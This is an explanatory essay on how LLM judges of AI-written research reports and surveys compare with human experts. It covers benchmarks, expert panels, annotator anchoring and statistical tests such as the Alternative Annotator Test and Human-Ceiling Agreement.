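*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for research reports on general subjects, such as the Cray-1 computer or the temperance movement, not literature reviews. For each subject, the researchers build a tree of linked Wikipedia topics. They turn every link into a question, such as whether the report covers the relationship between two particular things, instead of asking a judge for an overall opinion. The 144 tasks have 44,102 questions, which the systems writing the reports never see.

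Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 3,695 of these questions, taken from 12 reports, had a macro-F1 of 0.893 against human-reviewed labels (the F1 score averaged over the two labels, "covered" and "not covered"). Two newer models scored 0.840 and 0.865. The judges could also answer "partially", which counts as "not covered" in these scores. Treating it as a third label lowered all three models' scores.

Three experts also rated 72 reports from 1 to 10. If every covered link counts equally, the judge's scores have an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. Weighting the links by their position in the tree raises this to 0.83, even though the reports and the judge's verdicts are the same. So a good part of the disagreement between a judge and experts can come from how developers combine individual verdicts. However, each correlation covers only six reports on one task, and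 the method doesn't measure the quality of a report's structure or research suggestions.

### Do experts prefer human-written surveys?

AI systems won 23.0% of decisive matches against human drafts in LitReview Arena. In Yang and colleagues' small preference study, DeepSurvey won 83.3% of overall verdicts against published human surveys. In both comparisons, the experts knew the field and judged blind.

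The treatment of ties doesn't explain the conflict between the two results, because LitReview Arena's figure leaves ties out and doing the same for DeepSurvey's could only raise it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though the DeepSurvey study covered just six topics. DeepSurvey won 20 of 24 verdicts, so it had a clear majority on at least four topics. If its real chance of winning each topic were 23%, it would win four or more about 3% of the time.

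The two studies used similar topics. Five of DeepSurvey's six topics concern AI or robotics, and LitReview Arena's main test is entirely about AI. LitReview Arena also includes a pilot in biology, where human drafts won by a wider margin. The human surveys in the DeepSurvey study don't appear to be weak, with between 56 and 576 citations each.

The choice of systems is a better explanation, and the only one that has been tested directly. Most of the systems in LitReview Arena are general chatbots and research agents. The chatbots used about 8,000 tokens per review and the agents about 122,000, while DeepSurvey uses 2.28 million. LitReview Arena also tested two more specialised systems, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, on a subset of its topics. Human drafts still came first, but the gap in overall utility shrank to 80 points for Open Deep Research and 107 for SurveyForge. On the usual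 Elo scale, those systems would win 39% and 35% of their matches against human drafts.

SurveyForge appears in both papers, so their results can be compared through it. To win 83.3% of matches against the same human drafts, DeepSurvey would have to be rated about 386 points above SurveyForge and beat it in nine matches out of ten. Such a large gap seems unlikely, because the judge used by DeepSurvey's own developers scored it only 0.27 points out of 10 higher than SurveyForge. Better systems probably explain only part of the disagreement between the papers. An expert comparison of DeepSurvey with SurveyForge would settle this.

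GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Qwen3-235B judge all predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues used to score novelty in another experiment. The 23.0% figure therefore reflects an earlier generation of systems and could well be higher in a rerun with current ones.

High ratings for generated surveys don't establish how they compare with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues had three AI researchers rate 25 of SurveyWeave's surveys for usefulness to someone new to the topic, and the average was 4.28 out of 5. The raters saw no human-written surveys, which might have scored higher.

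The remaining differences are in the human drafts, the experts and the questions. *LitReview Arena* doesn't explain how its developers prepared the human drafts, for example whether they shortened published surveys to bring them closer in length to the AI reviews. Its experts passed a screening for each topic and had to justify every choice in writing, while DeepSurvey's experts were student and researcher volunteers with experience in the field. LitReview Arena asked which text an expert would rather start from. Yang and colleagues asked for an overall judgment with three components, one of which was content depth, DeepSurvey's main strength. Any of these differences could change the result substantially, and neither group varied them.

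## How the choice of experts and questions changes agreement

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI varied both the experts and the question the experts answered. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the judge of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer science questions from real users with long reports that cite papers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, which the benchmark averages:

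- answer recall, the share of a list of necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their claims
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, read the reports. In the largest test, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports on one question and ranking them by overall preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gives 600 pairs of reports.

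The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. Agreement is low partly because a tie from one expert and a winner from the other count as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

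The judge did better at ranking systems than at comparing individual reports. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The version used here also adjusts for ties.

| Comparison of judge and experts | All pairs | Pairs on which both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
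| System level, six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System level, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Instance level | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The system-level figures depend heavily on one system. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts disagree on the order of four of the 15 pairs of systems. Three of those four pairs include Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge placed second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues converted every report to one format, and they suspect that this made the experts view Elicit's reports less favorably. The effect of this formatting on Elicit may therefore account for much of the gap between 0.40 and 0.70.

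Without ties, an instance-level tau of 0.25 would mean that the judge orders about 62% of pairs correctly. Disagreement between the experts explains part of this weakness. The judge's verdict matched an expert's on 51.6% of pairs, while the experts matched each other on 55.0%. But on the pairs where both experts agreed, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, and expert disagreement can't explain those misses. Other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well as Gemini, matching the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs.

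### The question the experts answer

In two smaller tests, the experts judged each quality separately before ranking the reports. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage from 1 to 5 and checked whether citations supported five to eight central claims. In the first test, four "near-experts" chose 20 existing questions in or near their fields. In the second, all five experts acted as "deep experts" and wrote 25 questions on topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge and the experts favoured the same report.

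| Judge's score | Near-experts' overall preference | Near-experts' rating of the same quality | Deep experts' overall preference | Deep experts' rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
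| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The judge's answer recall score looks useless when compared with experts' overall preferences, but it does about as well as the other scores when compared with the same experts' ratings of coverage. A developer who had collected only overall preferences might have discarded it. A developer could also make the opposite mistake of treating sub-scores as validated because their total agrees well with overall preference.

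Even in the separate ratings, the experts and the judge often checked different claims, because the experts had picked their own. When 15 other researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked, they agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

Agreement can be much higher when people see the judge's answer first. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced DualGraph, a system that writes research reports, and checked the LLM judge that scored it. Five annotators with research experience read ten reports along with the judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria. They marked each score and its reasoning "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of their 1,270 marks, 97.5% were "reasonable", and all five accepted the judge's assessment on 88.6% of the criteria.

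Asking annotators whether they accept a given score is a much easier test than asking them to score independently. An annotator who would have given a report a 6 may well accept an 8 that comes with a sensible explanation. The 97.5% figure counts that as full agreement, while independent scoring would have shown a two-point difference.

Shi and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.95 among the annotators on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when nearly all labels are the same. The annotators made 32 "unreasonable" marks on 29 criteria, so they almost never objected to the same thing. Fleiss' kappa, by contrast, is between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on how the marks were distributed. The annotators may have had few real errors to find, but the result doesn't show that they would have recognised one. Changing some of the judge's scores by two points before showing them to the annotators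 would test this.

Hwang and colleagues tested how often experts keep their own answers after seeing the judge's. They took the 20 reports on which the judge and the experts had differed most and showed the experts 151 disagreements about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Some of the experts who switched were probably correcting real oversights. Still, most of the 151 judgments that counted as disagreements under independent scoring would have counted as "reasonable" in the DualGraph study.

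### Who the experts are

The judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts on 57.3%. Tau was 0.50 for near-experts and 0.25 for deep experts. In the follow-up on relevance, near-experts were more willing to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a specialist's assessment.

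That is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak. With 60 and 75 pairs, the difference of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of about −9 to 24, even if every pair is independent. The two groups also judged different questions, and one set may have been harder. The deep-expert test replaced Elicit with another system, but that should have raised agreement because Elicit had caused so much disagreement. On relevance, the judge matched the deep experts' ratings more often than the near-experts'.

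One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall. In a panel of three or four, replacing one person could change which LLM judge looks best.

The largest effect of changing the panel comes from a study of short news summaries. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, a public dataset in which 16 systems each summarised 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) had rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The table gives correlations between average scores, except in the last column, where one crowdworker's score replaces an average.

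| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores on the same summaries agree fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowd. A stronger judge would not have fixed the poor agreement with the crowd. As Narayanan moved from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

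The usual safeguard is to check the reliability of a panel's average by estimating how well it would correlate with the average of a second panel of the same kind. If single raters correlate at R, the average of k raters has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). For coherence, R was 0.493 among the crowdworkers, so the average of five passes with a reliability of 0.83. The average of the three experts also passes, with a reliability of 0.79.

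Reliability did not reveal the problem because it measures only whether raters agree with each other. The crowdworkers agreed, but not about which systems wrote better summaries. Narayanan found that the system behind a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average scores but only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. A reliable average that doesn't distinguish the systems can't validate a judge used to rank them. Anyone who has expert scores for several systems on the same topics can run this check on those scores.

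Narayanan doesn't identify the cause and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are bad raters. The procedures also differed, since the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating and the crowdworkers did not. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. A data error could also explain the result. If the released file attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the result would look much the same, and Narayanan's checks would not detect it.

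### Which texts they compare

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for subsets of their six systems, chosen by the experts' ranking.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two very different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three very different in quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

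For one pair of systems, the judge agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other, but for another pair, its agreement with experts is twelve points lower than theirs with each other. An agreement figure is therefore of little use unless readers know which systems were compared.

A few texts can also account for most of the disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official grading regulation and a model answer. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while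 the other two gave each between 6 and 8.

Without those three answers, alpha rises to 0.73. This increase proves little by itself, because leaving out the worst disagreements after seeing the scores nearly always raises agreement, but the explanation for the disagreements is more convincing. The regulation gives a correct answer 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but doesn't specify which category applies when the decisive citation is missing. Another sentence in the regulation might have fixed this where more careful grading would not. Similarly, a typical survey rubric doesn't specify how to score a well-organised survey that leaves out the field's most important paper.

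Akarajaradwong and colleagues then gave the 15 answers to 26 LLM judges. On the three disputed answers, 22 judges scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently agreed with the strict examiner. A developer who selects a judge for its agreement with the panel's average therefore favours the majority's reading, whether or not it is better.

A judge can also look superhuman when it is tested on texts that people disagree about. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,163 short descriptions of computer code, each rated by three people. On the descriptions where all three ratings differed, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating at an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. The study then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected the descriptions on which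 the other two disagreed. That rater showed about the same lead as GPT-4-turbo had. Selecting texts on which certain raters disagreed makes those raters look worse than any other rater.

Peer review shows roughly how much experts agree about scholarly work when they have no special training or detailed rubric. In 2014, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues' summary, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. At that rate, two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers would agree on 75% of decisions but have a kappa of only 0.33. A 2021 repeat with about five times as many papers found the same level of disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that roughly half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores is subjective.

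Reviewers of research papers must also decide whether a result is new and correct, so these figures don't apply directly to surveys. But human-human kappas in the small survey panels were about 0.70 to 0.85, far above 0.33. Shared rubrics, and training in at least one study, probably explain some of the difference, and easier comparisons may explain more of it. Experts who judged surveys by their own standards would probably agree less.

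### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Most survey studies report the judge's mean kappa beside the experts' and call the two close, which leaves open how close is close enough. The comparison can also be unfair to the experts if the judge is compared with their median rating while they are compared with each other, because a median is easier to match than one person's rating. The consensus scores that *DeepSurvey-Bench* may have used are also easier to match. He and colleagues give an example from ratings of commit messages, the notes that programmers write to explain a change. GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating at an alpha of 0.75, while the six human raters agreed with each other at 0.69. When each person was compared with the median of the other five, human agreement was 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

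*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that avoids this problem and gives a yes-or-no result. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. Suppose three experts compare two surveys and choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. When the third expert is left out, the judge matches both remaining experts and the third expert matches neither, so the judge is closer. When the first or second expert is left out, the judge and that expert each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

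Suppose the three experts and the judge compare 60 pairs. The judge contradicts a unanimous panel on nine pairs. The other two experts and the judge outvote the first expert on six pairs, the second on ten and the third on two. When the judge is compared with each expert in turn, the two are equally close to the remaining experts on all other pairs, which counts in favour of both.

| Expert left out | Judge closer | Expert closer | Judge at least as close | Expert at least as close | p-value with a margin of 0.2 |
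|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 85% | 90% | 0.012 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 85% | 83% | 0.002 |
| Third | 2 | 9 | 85% | 97% | 0.063 |

The test subtracts a margin from the expert's share, because a judge that is slightly worse but much cheaper may still be the better choice. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's reduced share. After a correction for testing three experts, the judge wins against the first two. Calderon and colleagues accept a judge that wins against at least half of the experts, so this one passes. Researchers can compare judges by the average of each judge's shares, which is 85% here.

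The result depends heavily on the margin and also on sample size. This judge would not win against any annotator with a margin of zero, or with a margin of 0.2 if the same proportions came from only 24 pairs. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and DeepSurvey probably has 24 verdicts.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, but survey studies usually assign different experts to different topics. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. It resembles the replacement test in the DeepSurvey paper, but it replaces one human label per item, limits the acceptable loss of agreement and accounts for sampling error by repeatedly resampling the items. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by a tenth at the panel size they used for calibration. For a panel with an alpha of 0.66, this means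 alpha may fall by 0.034.

Yang and colleagues' drop of 0.018 in Fleiss' kappa would be within that limit. But a judge passes only if the drop stays within the limit in about 95% of the resamples, which is doubtful with 24 verdicts. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

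Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), from He and colleagues, is a score rather than a test. It is 0 for a judge that draws scores at random with the same frequencies as the human scores, and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual experts as they are to each other. It weights each text by how much farther the random scorer is from the experts, on average, than the experts are from each other, or by zero if the random scorer is closer. HCA is the judge's weighted improvement over random scoring divided by the experts'.

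He and colleagues illustrate this with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where the random scorer uses all five scores equally often:

| Experts' scores | Judge's score | Distance between experts | Judge's distance from experts | Random scorer's distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 2.67 | no effect | 1.73 | 0 |

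The judge's weighted improvement is 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33) = 2.67. The experts' weighted improvement is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44. HCA is 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60, so the judge is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

On the second item alone, HCA would be 1.5. The judge is closer to the experts than they are to each other only because it gave the most common score. He et al. warn that a value above 1 doesn't mean better judgment. In their tests on software tasks, most judges scored below 1 on nearly every criterion. The exceptions were on code readability, where the human raters agreed so little that random scoring and human agreement were almost at the same point on the scale.

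HCA can also leave out a dispute. It would give all three answers that the Thai examiners contested a weight of zero, because the examiners' scores were further from each other than random scores would be from theirs. A developer would need to look at those answers separately to discover that the judges had agreed with one side.
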